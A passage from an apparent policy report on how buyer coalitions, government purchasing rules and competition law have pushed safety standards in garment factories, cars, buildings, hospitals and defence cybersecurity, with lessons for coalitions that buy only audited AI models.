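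Factory owners paid for most of the repairs themselves, while many of the same buyers pressed them for lower prices. Some owners raised production targets to cover the expense, and others closed their factories. The Accord required brands to agree to terms that made repairs affordable, but this was much harder to check than whether a factory had installed fire doors.

### The Accord's successors

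A Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to leave the country in 2018, after a factory owner it had excluded brought a case. After long negotiations, a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners have equal numbers of seats on its board. Owners therefore have a say that Brazil's soy farmers never had, but they also have influence over their own inspectors, which the Gujarat results suggest is a risk.

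The brands' legally binding promises moved to a separate agreement, the International Accord, in 2021. Brands and unions renewed it in November 2023 for an initial term that runs to autumn 2026, and they have extended the model to Pakistan. The Alliance's members split up after 2018, and many joined Nirapon, a voluntary successor.

Like the soy moratorium, the Accord faced opposition from producers and local courts, but its buyers kept inspection going by sharing control. Bangladeshi factories sold mainly to Europe and North America, so they couldn't easily replace these buyers, whereas soy traders had a large outside buyer in China.

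### What changed for workers

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used national labour surveys to estimate how the response to Rana Plaza affected clothing workers. Like Heilmayr and colleagues in their study of the soy moratorium, they combined two comparisons, one between clothing workers and other workers, and one between the districts with most of the export factories and the rest of the country.

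Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. The 2020 version of the study compared clothing workers with workers in a mix of other industries chosen to match earlier trends. It also found better conditions, by 0.45 standard deviations, but found that women's wages had fallen by 20–25% by 2016. Because the direction of the wage result depends on the method, it is safer to say that better conditions didn't clearly lower workers' pay than that the reforms raised it.

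Neither estimate isolates the Accord's effect, because the government raised the industry's minimum wage in December 2013 and buyers outside both agreements may also have become more careful.

*Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau 2024) provides cleaner evidence about one part of the Alliance's work. Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees existed mainly on paper. The Alliance's buyers enforced the rule at some randomly chosen suppliers but not yet at others. The experiment covered 84 factories, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, and the programme lasted six months.

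Factories subject to the enforcement complied better with the law and became somewhat safer, with no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The gains were largest in factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories didn't improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. All 84 factories supplied Alliance members, so the experiment measures the effect of enforcing one more rule, not of the whole scheme.

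The result for badly managed factories is a problem for any coalition that relies on pressure alone. A producer may fail to comply because it doesn't know how, and the least competent producers may also be the most dangerous. Dropping them protects the coalition's own supply, but they remain dangerous if they find buyers outside the coalition.

### Whether compliance brings more orders

A producer might also meet a standard to win business. In *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), Greg Distelhorst and Richard Locke studied the orders that a large sourcing agent placed with about 2,000 factories in developing countries. Factories that began to meet basic labour and environmental standards then received about 4% more business a year on average. Most of the effect came from clothing, an industry that campaigners had targeted for decades.

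For a factory that sells $5 million of goods a year through the agent, a 4% increase is $200,000 in extra sales. At a profit margin of 5%, that adds $10,000 a year in profit, which might pay for fire extinguishers and training but not for rebuilding a staircase.

In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (2020), Matthew Amengual, Distelhorst and Danny Tobin matched labour audits with the purchase orders of a single retailer known for taking labour conditions seriously. The company persuaded some factories to improve and dropped some of the worst. But factories that improved didn't get more orders. If anything, orders grew at factories where standards got worse. These factories weren't noticeably cheaper, and the researchers attribute the pattern to supply relationships that made it hard to move orders. The extra orders could also have caused the decline in standards, since a factory with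 a sudden rush of orders may break overtime limits.

The two studies differ less than they first appear to, because one averages over many buyers and measures what happens when a factory passes a threshold, while the other measures one buyer's response to smaller changes. Both suggest that extra orders are a weaker incentive than the threat of losing a customer. A factory that faces only that threat has reason to do just enough to keep its buyers, but little reason to improve further.

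AI buyers may be even less able to reward gradual improvement if they have built their software around one developer's model. They could write the reward into the contract, for example by agreeing to buy more each year that the developer passes an independent test.

### What separated the schemes that worked

Penalties seem to matter most. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an account of King's research, says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside inspectors. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had no outside inspectors and imposed no penalties. Gujarat had severe penalties before the experiment, but many violators escaped them because of false reports. The Bangladesh agreements used inspectors whom the factories didn't pay, and the penalty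 for a factory was losing many customers at once.

The case for binding arbitration is less clear. Unions could not bring the same kind of claim against Alliance members, yet the members' factories reported a similar repair rate. But the Alliance was a small group of large companies, which can watch each other easily, and the stricter Accord was working in the same country and sometimes in the same factories. Arbitration probably matters more in a coalition of 200 buyers, where one member can neglect its duties unnoticed.

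The schemes also differed in what they measured. An engineer can test a fire door or sample waste water, and a second engineer can repeat the test. Many of Responsible Care's practices were procedures, which a company could follow without polluting any less. Company-level AI standards often resemble Responsible Care, since they ask developers to have policies, appoint responsible staff and report on their own progress. A coalition could instead ask for repeatable tests, such as having specialists try to steal a developer's model and a second team repeat a fifth of the attempts.

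## Government and employer purchasing rules before AI

The brands that paid for factory inspections in Bangladesh still had to compete with shops selling shirts from uninspected factories. A government that buys cars or office buildings has no such competitor, and its officials can't quietly drop a purchasing rule when they get a cheaper offer. A single government order may also be large enough for a supplier to set up production for it.

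Other features of public purchasing work against a safety standard. The law may require officials to take the lowest bid, or cap the price they can pay. An agency in a hurry can waive the rule. If only one or two companies make the product, they can refuse the terms. A new government can cancel the last one's requirements. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to buy cleaner vehicles, electricity and building materials, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

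### Safety features in federal cars

*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred U.S. federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and carmakers then had a year and 90 days to meet them. GSA issued 17 standards in June 1965 for the 1967 models, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

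Carmakers soon fitted many safety features to all their cars, not just those the government bought. Chrysler made rear seat belts standard in April 1965, and Ford and American Motors planned to do the same for their 1966 models, according to *Report From the Editor* (Lewis, 1965). Prices rose by $15–23, though customers could still order a car without the belts. Time's *Steps Toward Safety* reported that General Motors made six features standard on its 1966 cars, including padded dashboards. Collapsible steering columns and dual brakes were standard in almost all 1967 models. The general federal safety rules didn't apply until the 1968 models.

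The government's own orders were too small to explain this. Even in the 1980s, GSA bought only about 50,000 vehicles a year, equal to roughly half of 1% of the nine million or so 1966-model cars sold in the United States. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars, 5,000 of them to the government, and a safety feature costs $20 per car. Fitting it to every car costs $20 million. Building a special version for the government costs only $1 million, even if the small production run adds $200 to the cost of each car. A carmaker that cared only about the government's business would have built the special version.

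But carmakers also faced pressure from legislators. By the 1966 model year, about 30 states had followed Illinois in requiring front seat belts. Congress then moved quickly, as Weingroff (2021) describes in *A Moment in Time*. Senate hearings on traffic safety opened in March 1965, and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared that November. President Johnson proposed national standards in March 1966 and signed the safety act in September. Time wrote of the 1967 models, in *The Safety Lines*, that "Detroit is trying to be ahead of the Government."

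Much of the engineering was older than the purchase rule. By the time the government considered a general standard for steering columns, manufacturers had spent more than eight years working on columns that absorb the force of a crash, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978).

The purchase rule probably mattered most as a first draft of the law. Of the 22 original car standards that Bunch and Kubacki list, 16 came at least partly from GSA's. The new safety agency had very little time to write its rules, and GSA had already written some. Before the act passed, Automotive Fleet's *Looking Ahead to Safety Action* predicted that GSA's requirements would tend to become minimum requirements and a base for legislation. The effects of purchasing and of expected regulation are therefore hard to separate completely, because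 carmakers could tell from the purchase rule what the regulation would probably require.

Whatever the cause, the cars became safer. GAO compared model years using accident records from North Carolina and New York, and found 15–25% fewer deaths and serious injuries in 1966–68 models than in older ones. Of these models, the general rules applied only to the 1968 ones.

The government's purchases soon ran into trouble over price. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, a trade-magazine article hostile to the safety rules, reports that agencies could pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, a limit Congress had not raised for ten years. Dealers paid more than $1,900 for similar cars. When GSA asked for bids on 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors replied, instead of the usual three or four companies. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suggested that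 the three biggest carmakers were secretly boycotting the government, but they may have seen no profit at that price, in which case the government would have had to pay more to get cars that met its standards.

GSA also stopped setting its own stricter safety standards once the general law covered every car. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged it to "again undertake" standards that went beyond the general ones.

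### Five thousand cars with airbags

In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration went beyond the legal minimum by ordering 5,000 1985 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. Ford was the only bidder. The airbags added an estimated $1,050 per car, according to GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid the extra from its own budget. In a speech about the purchase, NHTSA said it hoped manufacturers would offer airbags to anyone who wanted them.

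The order came to fewer than one in 2,000 of the cars Americans bought in 1985. The Defense Department bought 300 of the 1985 model. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that GSA bought none the following year because it couldn't agree on a price with Ford. GSA bought another 1,500 in 1987.

*Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* (Roberts, 1989) reports 167 crashes in which an airbag inflated, including 41 in police cars that NHTSA had equipped separately. None of the crashes caused a severe or critical injury. GAO had warned that the project was too small to measure how many lives airbags saved, but expected it to show whether a carmaker could produce airbags reliably and whether drivers would accept them.

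Ford began offering airbags to other customers, and several insurance companies bought Tempos for their own staff. But regulation pushed carmakers much harder. On 11 July 1984, before Ford had delivered the first government Tempo, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to fit driver airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). In 1988, shortly before the deadline, Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines.

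Dole's order required carmakers to act, but it doesn't explain why they chose airbags, since belts would have satisfied it. The Tempos may have influenced that choice by showing that airbags worked on ordinary roads. This is plausible but hard to test, because every carmaker faced the same order and could see the same results.

### Green buildings in California

City governments offer a better test, because some adopted a purchasing rule while similar cities nearby didn't. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED. The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, runs LEED and awards points for features from bicycle racks to the clean-up of polluted land. The cities' rules didn't bind private developers, so any effect on private buildings was a spillover.

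Cities with such rules were already larger, richer and greener than others. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Priuses on the road, which they used as a sign of how much residents cared about the environment. They excluded the state's four largest cities, which had no good match, and seven cities that also imposed green rules on private buildings.

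By 2008, a city had about 2.1 more private LEED projects than its matched cities for each year since it adopted its rule. This is almost 30% of the average city's total of 7.4. City governments registered about 0.56 extra projects a year, so there were nearly four extra private projects for each extra public one. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a digest of an earlier draft, reports a larger effect, with LEED spreading nearly twice as fast in cities with a rule. The later, smaller estimate is safer to use.

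The rules also seem to have affected neighbouring cities that had none. Private projects there increased by about 12% of the average for each year since the neighbour's rule began. Faster permits for green projects are therefore less likely to explain the main result, since local officials had no power over the city next door.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare each city with itself before and after the rule. In this comparison, the increase in the cities that adopted a rule could have been due to chance, though the increase in neighbouring cities was clearer.

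Cities with a rule also gained about nine more LEED-accredited architects, contractors and other professionals a year than similar cities without one, although this estimate is less certain. Simcoe and Toffel think that architects and developers had each been waiting for the other to take up LEED, and that city orders gave architects their first customers for it. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which suggests that the rules didn't work mainly by making people aware of LEED. It was also no larger in small cities, where a larger effect would be expected if the rules had mainly made suppliers compete harder on price.

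AI safety testing may face a similar deadlock. Few firms will train specialists to test a developer's security until buyers require such tests, which buyers can't do until enough specialists exist. A government that regularly ordered these tests could create a profession of testers whom private buyers could then hire.

But private developers also benefited from green buildings. Certified buildings rented for 3–5% more, and some probably used less energy, so a developer who ignored the standard saved on construction but could lose rent. A private AI buyer gets no such reward for protecting strangers. Simcoe and Toffel also caution that governments are unusually large customers in construction, and that they didn't measure whether the extra buildings saved any energy. Most of their data show when developers registered projects, which happens before construction.

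### Employers and hospitals

Large private employers tried something similar in American health care. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. In 2000 large companies founded the Leapfrog Group, whose members eventually bought health care for more than 30 million people. They asked hospitals to have doctors enter prescriptions by computer, which can catch dangerous doses, and to staff intensive care units with specialists. They also wanted patients who needed some risky operations to go to hospitals that performed them often. Leapfrog published each hospital's answers to a voluntary survey.

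Hospitals were slow to adopt Leapfrog's safety standards. From 2002 to 2007, John Moran and Dennis Scanlon tracked hospitals in the areas Leapfrog had targeted first. The share with computerised prescribing rose from about 3% to 8%, and the share with the required intensive care staffing rose from about 15% to 21%. The share that answered Leapfrog's survey didn't change. Moran and Scanlon point out that hospitals faced no serious threat of losing business if they ignored the standards.

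Employees want to use the nearest hospital or the one where their doctor works, and an employer that refused to pay for it could lose staff to other companies. Suppose a hospital gets 10% of its $200 million in revenue from Leapfrog members, and the members manage to send one in twenty of those patients elsewhere. The hospital loses $1 million in revenue and less than that in profit, while a prescribing system could cost several million dollars. Most hospitals installed one only after 2009, when Congress offered them billions of dollars for electronic records and threatened to cut Medicare payments to those without them.

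Evidence that the standards saved lives is also thin. In 2009 Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared 155 hospitals' scores on Leapfrog's list of safe practices with their death rates. After adjustment for differences between patients, about 2% of patients died in both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring hospitals. Hospitals reported their own scores, so some may have exaggerated. The study is also weak evidence about the original three standards, since the list covered many other practices.

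In a later test, Jane Metzger and colleagues (2010) had 62 hospitals enter dangerous orders for imaginary patients into their prescribing systems. The systems caught only about half of the orders that would have killed a real patient. A hospital could have met a rule that merely required a system even if its software missed these orders, so buyers should also check how well the system works.

### Security certificates for American defence suppliers

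Many of the US Defense Department's suppliers have no comparable customer, so the department can threaten them in a way that Leapfrog's employers couldn't. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently put the required controls in place.

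One contractor's cybersecurity score, like the factory audits in Gujarat, depended heavily on who did the measuring. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. The next year an outside consultant scored it at −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company didn't correct its score for almost a year and later paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks. The department estimates that it will eventually cover about 221,000 companies. About 139,000 of them handle only less sensitive information and can assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. About 77,000 need a private assessor's certificate every three years, and about 1,500 also need a government assessment.

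The Trump administration launched CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, in 2020. The Biden administration suspended and simplified it in 2021, and the rule that puts it into contracts took effect only in November 2025. The rule's first year relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside certificates were to become a normal condition for new contracts involving the more sensitive information on 10 November 2026, with full coverage due in November 2028. When the first phase began, only a few hundred companies had such a certificate, fewer than 1% of those that will need one. If assessors can't keep up, the department will have to delay contracts, accept fewer bidders or grant the waivers that the rule allows.

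The department estimates that an outside assessment will cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The estimate excludes the security work itself, because contractors were already supposed to have done it. A machine shop that sold $400,000 of parts a year to defence customers at an 8% profit would earn $96,000 from them over three years. That is less than the assessment costs, so the shop would do better to leave the defence market. With $600,000 in annual sales, it would earn $144,000 and have a reason to stay.

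It is too early to know how many suppliers will leave or whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. GAO has reported that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, before CMMC applied to anyone, so a continuing decline would be weak evidence against the scheme.

Under CMMC, a contractor can keep the Defense Department's information on a separate, well-protected network and leave its other systems unchanged. In this respect CMMC resembles a product-level standard, and other customers may gain little from it. Protecting one network wouldn't be enough for an AI developer if copies of its model were kept elsewhere, since a thief could take any unprotected copy.

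CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that federal buying power helped make the government's cybersecurity framework a de facto standard around the world. Wide use of the framework isn't evidence of fewer successful attacks, however. CSET recommends similar purchasing rules for AI, with expensive audits only for the riskier systems.

### Britain's cheaper certificate

Since October 2014 the British government has required a certificate called Cyber Essentials, or proof of equivalent protection, for central government contracts that involve certain personal data or computer services. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over who can log in, and protection against malicious software. An assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire and, for the more expensive Cyber Essentials Plus, also tests its systems. The basic certificate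 costs a few hundred pounds a year, so the fee alone probably deters few suppliers, but bringing an old computer system up to standard may be expensive.

Few businesses other than government suppliers have obtained the cyber security certificate. In the government's 2025 survey of cyber security breaches, only about 3% of businesses said they had it. The green-building rules spread further among private buyers, perhaps because tenants could see a building's certificate and were willing to pay for it.

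British officials often cite insurance data showing that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims. The data don't come from an experiment, and firms that get certified are probably more careful in other ways. St. James's Place, a wealth management company, required the roughly 2,800 small firms that sell its services to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and says that security incidents then fell by 80%. That before-and-after figure has no comparison group, and the company may have introduced other protections at the same time.

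Researchers at Lancaster University tested the controls more directly. They took 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and worked out which the controls would counter on typical small firms' networks. The controls countered nearly all of them, at least partly. This suggests that the standard requires the right measures, but it doesn't show that every certified company takes them.

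The researchers looked only at common attacks that need little skill. AI developers must also guard against foreign intelligence services, which can spend years trying to steal a valuable model. CMMC's highest level is meant to protect against such attackers, but it covers fewer than 1% of the companies in the scheme, and the department doesn't plan to require it widely until November 2027.

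## What courts and competition authorities allow

The US Defense Department can set a security standard for its suppliers without consulting any other buyer, but companies that agree on a standard together have to consider competition law. A coalition strong enough to stop undercutting can look like an unlawful *buyers' cartel*, in which buyers agree on the terms they will accept instead of competing for supplies. In 1948, for example, the US Supreme Court held that sugar refiners in California couldn't lawfully agree on what to pay farmers for beets. Brazilian investigators took a similar view of the soy moratorium.

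A safety coalition is more effective when its members have a large combined market share and face penalties for buying elsewhere. Competition authorities see both as warning signs of a cartel, even though the coalition has a different purpose.

### Group boycotts in American law

A *group boycott* is an agreement among firms to refuse to deal with someone, or to deal only on certain terms. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't consider whether they did any harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An excluded company that wins its case can recover three times its losses.

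*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) involved about 100 office-supply shops that bought stock through a shared wholesaler and split its profits. In 1978 they expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without giving a reason or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same price but lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 in its last year. It argued that the expulsion was an automatically illegal boycott. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that small shops can cut their costs and compete better with large ones by buying together, and that such a group needs rules for its members. The rule of reason therefore applied unless the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete.

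The Court added that a fair hearing would not make an automatically illegal boycott lawful. The same applies to an appeals process in an AI coalition, though it may make the coalition fairer.

Most of the boycotts that the Supreme Court had found automatically illegal were attempts to cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers. In one of those cases, *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that the American Gas Association, whose members included rival manufacturers, had unfairly refused to certify its gas burner. It said utilities then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used the burner. The Court held that the manufacturer could pursue its claim even though it was only one small company.

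A court would probably apply the rule of reason to banks that refuse an unaudited AI model, because the banks don't compete with its developer. The legal risk is greater if the developer's rivals help to write the standard. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring helped to pack a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 voters, and the meeting rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that competition law applied, even though many governments adopt the association's code as law. Amazon and Google buy AI and also own shares in Anthropic, so a coalition that let them set its standard would raise the suspicion that they were using it to exclude Anthropic's rivals.

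### When the cause is good

Under the rule of reason, a safety coalition can't justify a boycott just by showing that it prevents accidents. It needs to show a benefit to competition, such as giving buyers information they can trust. The US Supreme Court rejected the safety defence in 1978, in a case against an engineers' professional society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, much as supporters of a safety coalition argue that competition from cheaper producers leads to unsafe products. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, even where safety is at stake.

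*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) applied the same principle to lawyers who defended poor clients. In 1983 about 100 lawyers did most of the court-appointed criminal defence work in Washington, D.C., for $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until their pay rose, and about 90% of them kept to the agreement. Two weeks later, with the criminal courts close to collapse, the city raised the rate to $35. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that poor defendants now had better lawyers. It still found the boycott automatically illegal because competitors had jointly withheld their services to get a higher price.

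The lawyers had relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to press for desegregated schools, Black police officers and other changes. A state judge held the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and more than 100 individuals liable for about $1.25 million. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's free-speech clause protected the peaceful parts of the boycott, and that merchants could recover only losses caused by violence or threats of it.

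In the lawyers' case, the Court explained that the Mississippi boycotters had wanted equal treatment and no special advantage, while the lawyers wanted higher fees. People who cancel an AI subscription in protest are much closer to the Mississippi boycotters. Banks that agree to buy only audited AI are harder to classify. They would pay more for their models, so they wouldn't profit as the lawyers did. But if all of them accept the same extra cost, none has to fear being undercut by another. That is a commercial advantage, and it makes the agreement look self-interested.

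### Clothes with university logos

The Worker Rights Consortium, a non-profit group with about 180 affiliated American universities and colleges, tried to design a buyers' programme that these rules would allow. It wanted clothes with university logos to come from factories that paid a living wage, which it estimated at about three times the usual wage on average.

Under the Designated Suppliers Program, a university could write the standard into its contracts with brands such as Nike. The brand would have to buy a set share of that university's clothes from approved factories, pay them enough to cover the required wage and sign contracts of at least three years. These terms would protect factories that raised wages from immediately losing their orders to cheaper ones.

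The consortium asked the Justice Department whether it would object to the program, and the department refused to clear the first version. Nova (2008), in *Designated Suppliers Program*, told the universities that the consortium was withdrawing its request but expected a later administration to be more sympathetic. In December 2011, Pozen (2011), the acting head of the department's antitrust division, wrote that the department had no present intention of challenging a revised version.

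Pozen's reasons were that universities and brands could decline the terms, that the terms were unlikely to have much effect on competition in licensing or clothing sales, and that the factories would employ only a tiny part of the workforce. Pozen added that the programme might even increase competition by giving shoppers reliable information about working conditions.

Baker & Miller's *Designated Suppliers Program for University-Licensed Products* (2011), the request from the consortium's lawyers, describes a programme in which each university would decide alone whether to take part, which contracts to include and whether to punish a brand that broke the terms. The universities would take no collective action against a university that stayed out or a brand that refused. The lawyers expected the standard to add 1–6% to the retail price of clothes from approved factories.

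Pozen's letter offers little legal support for a large coalition. It stated the department's intentions at the time and couldn't prevent a private lawsuit. The programme's small scale reassured the department, but it would also limit the programme's effect on factories. Unlike the signatories of the Bangladesh Accord, the universities didn't promise to drop a factory together.

Sharing audit results raises fewer problems if companies don't agree on whom to refuse. The U.S. Department of Justice had no objection to a database in which companies could voluntarily share what they knew about workplace conditions in factories (*Justice Department Reviews Manufacturers’ Plan to Share Information about Factory Workplace Conditions*, 2006). The oil companies' tanker reports work similarly.

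### European rules on joint standards

In 2023 the European Commission adopted guidelines with a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. Colangelo (2024) describes the chapter as cautiously confirming the Commission's traditional approach, with a "soft safe harbour" for joint standards. A standard inside the safe harbour is unlikely to break competition law, while one outside it needs a closer look but may still be lawful.

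To qualify, the firms have to let any competitor take part in setting the standard, or adopt it later on equal terms. They can't force anyone to join, and they can't stop members from going further than the standard requires. They also can't exchange more commercially sensitive information than the standard needs. Either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the firms it covers must have no more than 20% of any affected market.

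The Commission gives an invented example of a fair-trade fruit label whose members sell between 12% and 20% of various fruits. The label probably qualifies because members remain free to sell other fruit. In another invented example, firms with 85% of the EU's clothing sales refuse to sell clothes from factories that pay less than a set wage. Factory wages rise by 20%, but shop prices change by between −0.5% and +0.8%. The Commission concludes that this agreement is also unlikely to restrict competition, because customers pay hardly any more.

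By this reasoning, even a very large coalition of AI buyers could be lawful if AI is a small part of its members' costs. If audited models cost 20% more, total costs rise by 0.4% for a bank where AI makes up 2% of costs. They rise by 6% for the contract-review firm in the earlier example, where the model makes up 30%.

If customers pay noticeably more, the firms have to show that those same customers get enough in return. Benefits to other people don't count in full. The Commission gives the example of cotton grown with less fertiliser and water, which helps people near the fields but not shoppers in Europe. The firms could count that benefit only to the extent that shoppers were willing to pay for it.

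Suppose banks agree on an AI audit rule that costs their customers €30 million and prevents an expected €200 million of harm to society. If customers would have suffered 40% of that harm, their share of the benefit is €80 million, which outweighs the cost. If they would have suffered only 10%, their share is €20 million, and the agreement fails this test even though society as a whole gains. An agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would affect nearly everyone therefore passes more easily than one to prevent harm to people in another country. But the banks would also need evidence that the audits reduced the risk, which is hard to get for something that has never happened. It is also uncertain whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The chapter doesn't mention it, but its list of possible goals is open-ended.

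The Commission recognises the problem of undercutting. It notes that if only two out of ten manufacturers give up their most polluting washing machines, customers can buy similar ones from the other eight. In another example, all the manufacturers agree to stop selling inefficient machines, which make up 35% of sales. Buyers pay at least €40–70 more but get the money back through lower bills, and advertising campaigns had already failed to change what people bought. The Commission considers this agreement lawful. A large market share can therefore help justify an agreement in Europe, whereas Pozen was reassured by a small one.

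### Limits on public buyers

An American state's purchasing conditions must not conflict with federal law. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a state authority cleaning up the harbour required its contractors to accept a labour agreement in which unions promised not to strike. Non-union contractors objected that the state was interfering in labour relations, which Congress had reserved for federal law. The Supreme Court sided with the authority because it was acting like an ordinary purchaser that wanted its project finished on time.

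Wisconsin lost a similar argument in the *Gould* case (1986). It had refused to buy from companies that broke federal labour law three times in five years. The Supreme Court decided that the state was punishing companies for past conduct, which was a job for federal authorities. In *Crosby* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized bids from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and left the president room to adjust them, and the state's stricter rule interfered with that federal policy.

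The Boston authority's condition covered work on one project, while Wisconsin and Massachusetts tried to influence what suppliers did elsewhere. So a state that requires a security audit of the model it buys has a stronger legal position than one that applies a company-level standard, such as refusing any developer with a poor safety record. But Wisconsin and Massachusetts lost because their rules conflicted with particular federal laws, so a state's AI rule would be most vulnerable if Congress legislated on the same subject. The state could also defend a company-level standard by arguing that a model's security depends on the security of the company that stores it.

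Governments that have joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, including the United States and the EU, must also treat suppliers from other member countries no worse than their own on the contracts it covers. Technical requirements can't create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and conditions for taking part must relate to a supplier's ability to do the work. A government could require the same audit of American and European developers, but it would have trouble justifying a rule that only its own country's auditors could carry it out. The agreement allows exceptions for national security and for protecting human life. China hasn't joined, so the agreement gives Moonshot no right to equal treatment.

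A supplier can also challenge its exclusion under domestic law, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### An agreement to buy only audited AI

American companies have less official guidance on such agreements than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the American Action Forum, the agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't address technologies such as AI. One earlier statement, which the agencies dropped in 2023, covered hospitals that bought supplies together. Under that statement, the agencies would not normally object if the hospitals together bought less than 35% of the product sold in the market and each hospital spent less than 20% of its revenue on it.

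On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC asked for comments on possible new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked for clearer rules on joint AI standards and safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics cited an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but weren't sure what they could lawfully share. Lawfare has published proposals for legal safe harbours for safety cooperation between developers, but these wouldn't necessarily cover the developers' customers.

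Suppose ten banks or hospitals want to buy only AI models that have passed an independent security audit. The cases and guidelines above suggest which features would matter:

| Feature | Lower legal risk | Higher legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a model | Each buyer decides alone | All must refuse it together |
| Setting the standard | Independent experts publish the tests | Rival developers control the tests |
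| Access to the audit | Any developer can apply | Only invited developers can apply |
| Sharing information | Audit results | Prices paid and purchasing plans |
| Price of the model | Each buyer negotiates its own | Buyers agree on a maximum |
| Buyers outside the agreement | Free to buy any model | Members put pressure on them to join |
| Effect on customers | Little or no rise in prices | A large rise with no clear benefit to them |

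An agreement with all the lower-risk features would resemble the university programme, but it would bring back collective action problems. The remedies described earlier were a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs and a deposit that members lose for cheating, and both are plainly agreements. Buyers who each decide alone can share an audit but can't promise one another to act on it.

The coalition, however, may not need most of the market. In the earlier example of a developer with $10 billion in revenue, buyers with 20% of its sales could make a company-level standard worth meeting. If those buyers have no more than 20% of any affected market, they are within the Commission's limit and below the 35% that the American agencies once accepted for hospitals. But a coalition this small would do little to stop outside buyers from supporting a less careful developer.

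The ten banks could also ask the government to require audits of every bank's AI. In the lawyers' case, the Supreme Court confirmed that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that hurts their rivals. In Europe, firms aren't liable for an agreement that a public authority compelled them to make, but encouragement from officials doesn't protect them. A legal requirement would stop banks in the same country from undercutting each other with unaudited models, and no bank would have to trust another's promise.

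## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

A buyer can also refuse a product because its seller is too careful. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, did this in early 2026 when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. A consumer boycott of ChatGPT that had begun a few weeks earlier then grew quickly.

### From negotiation to blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In other ways the policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, since it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.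 The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

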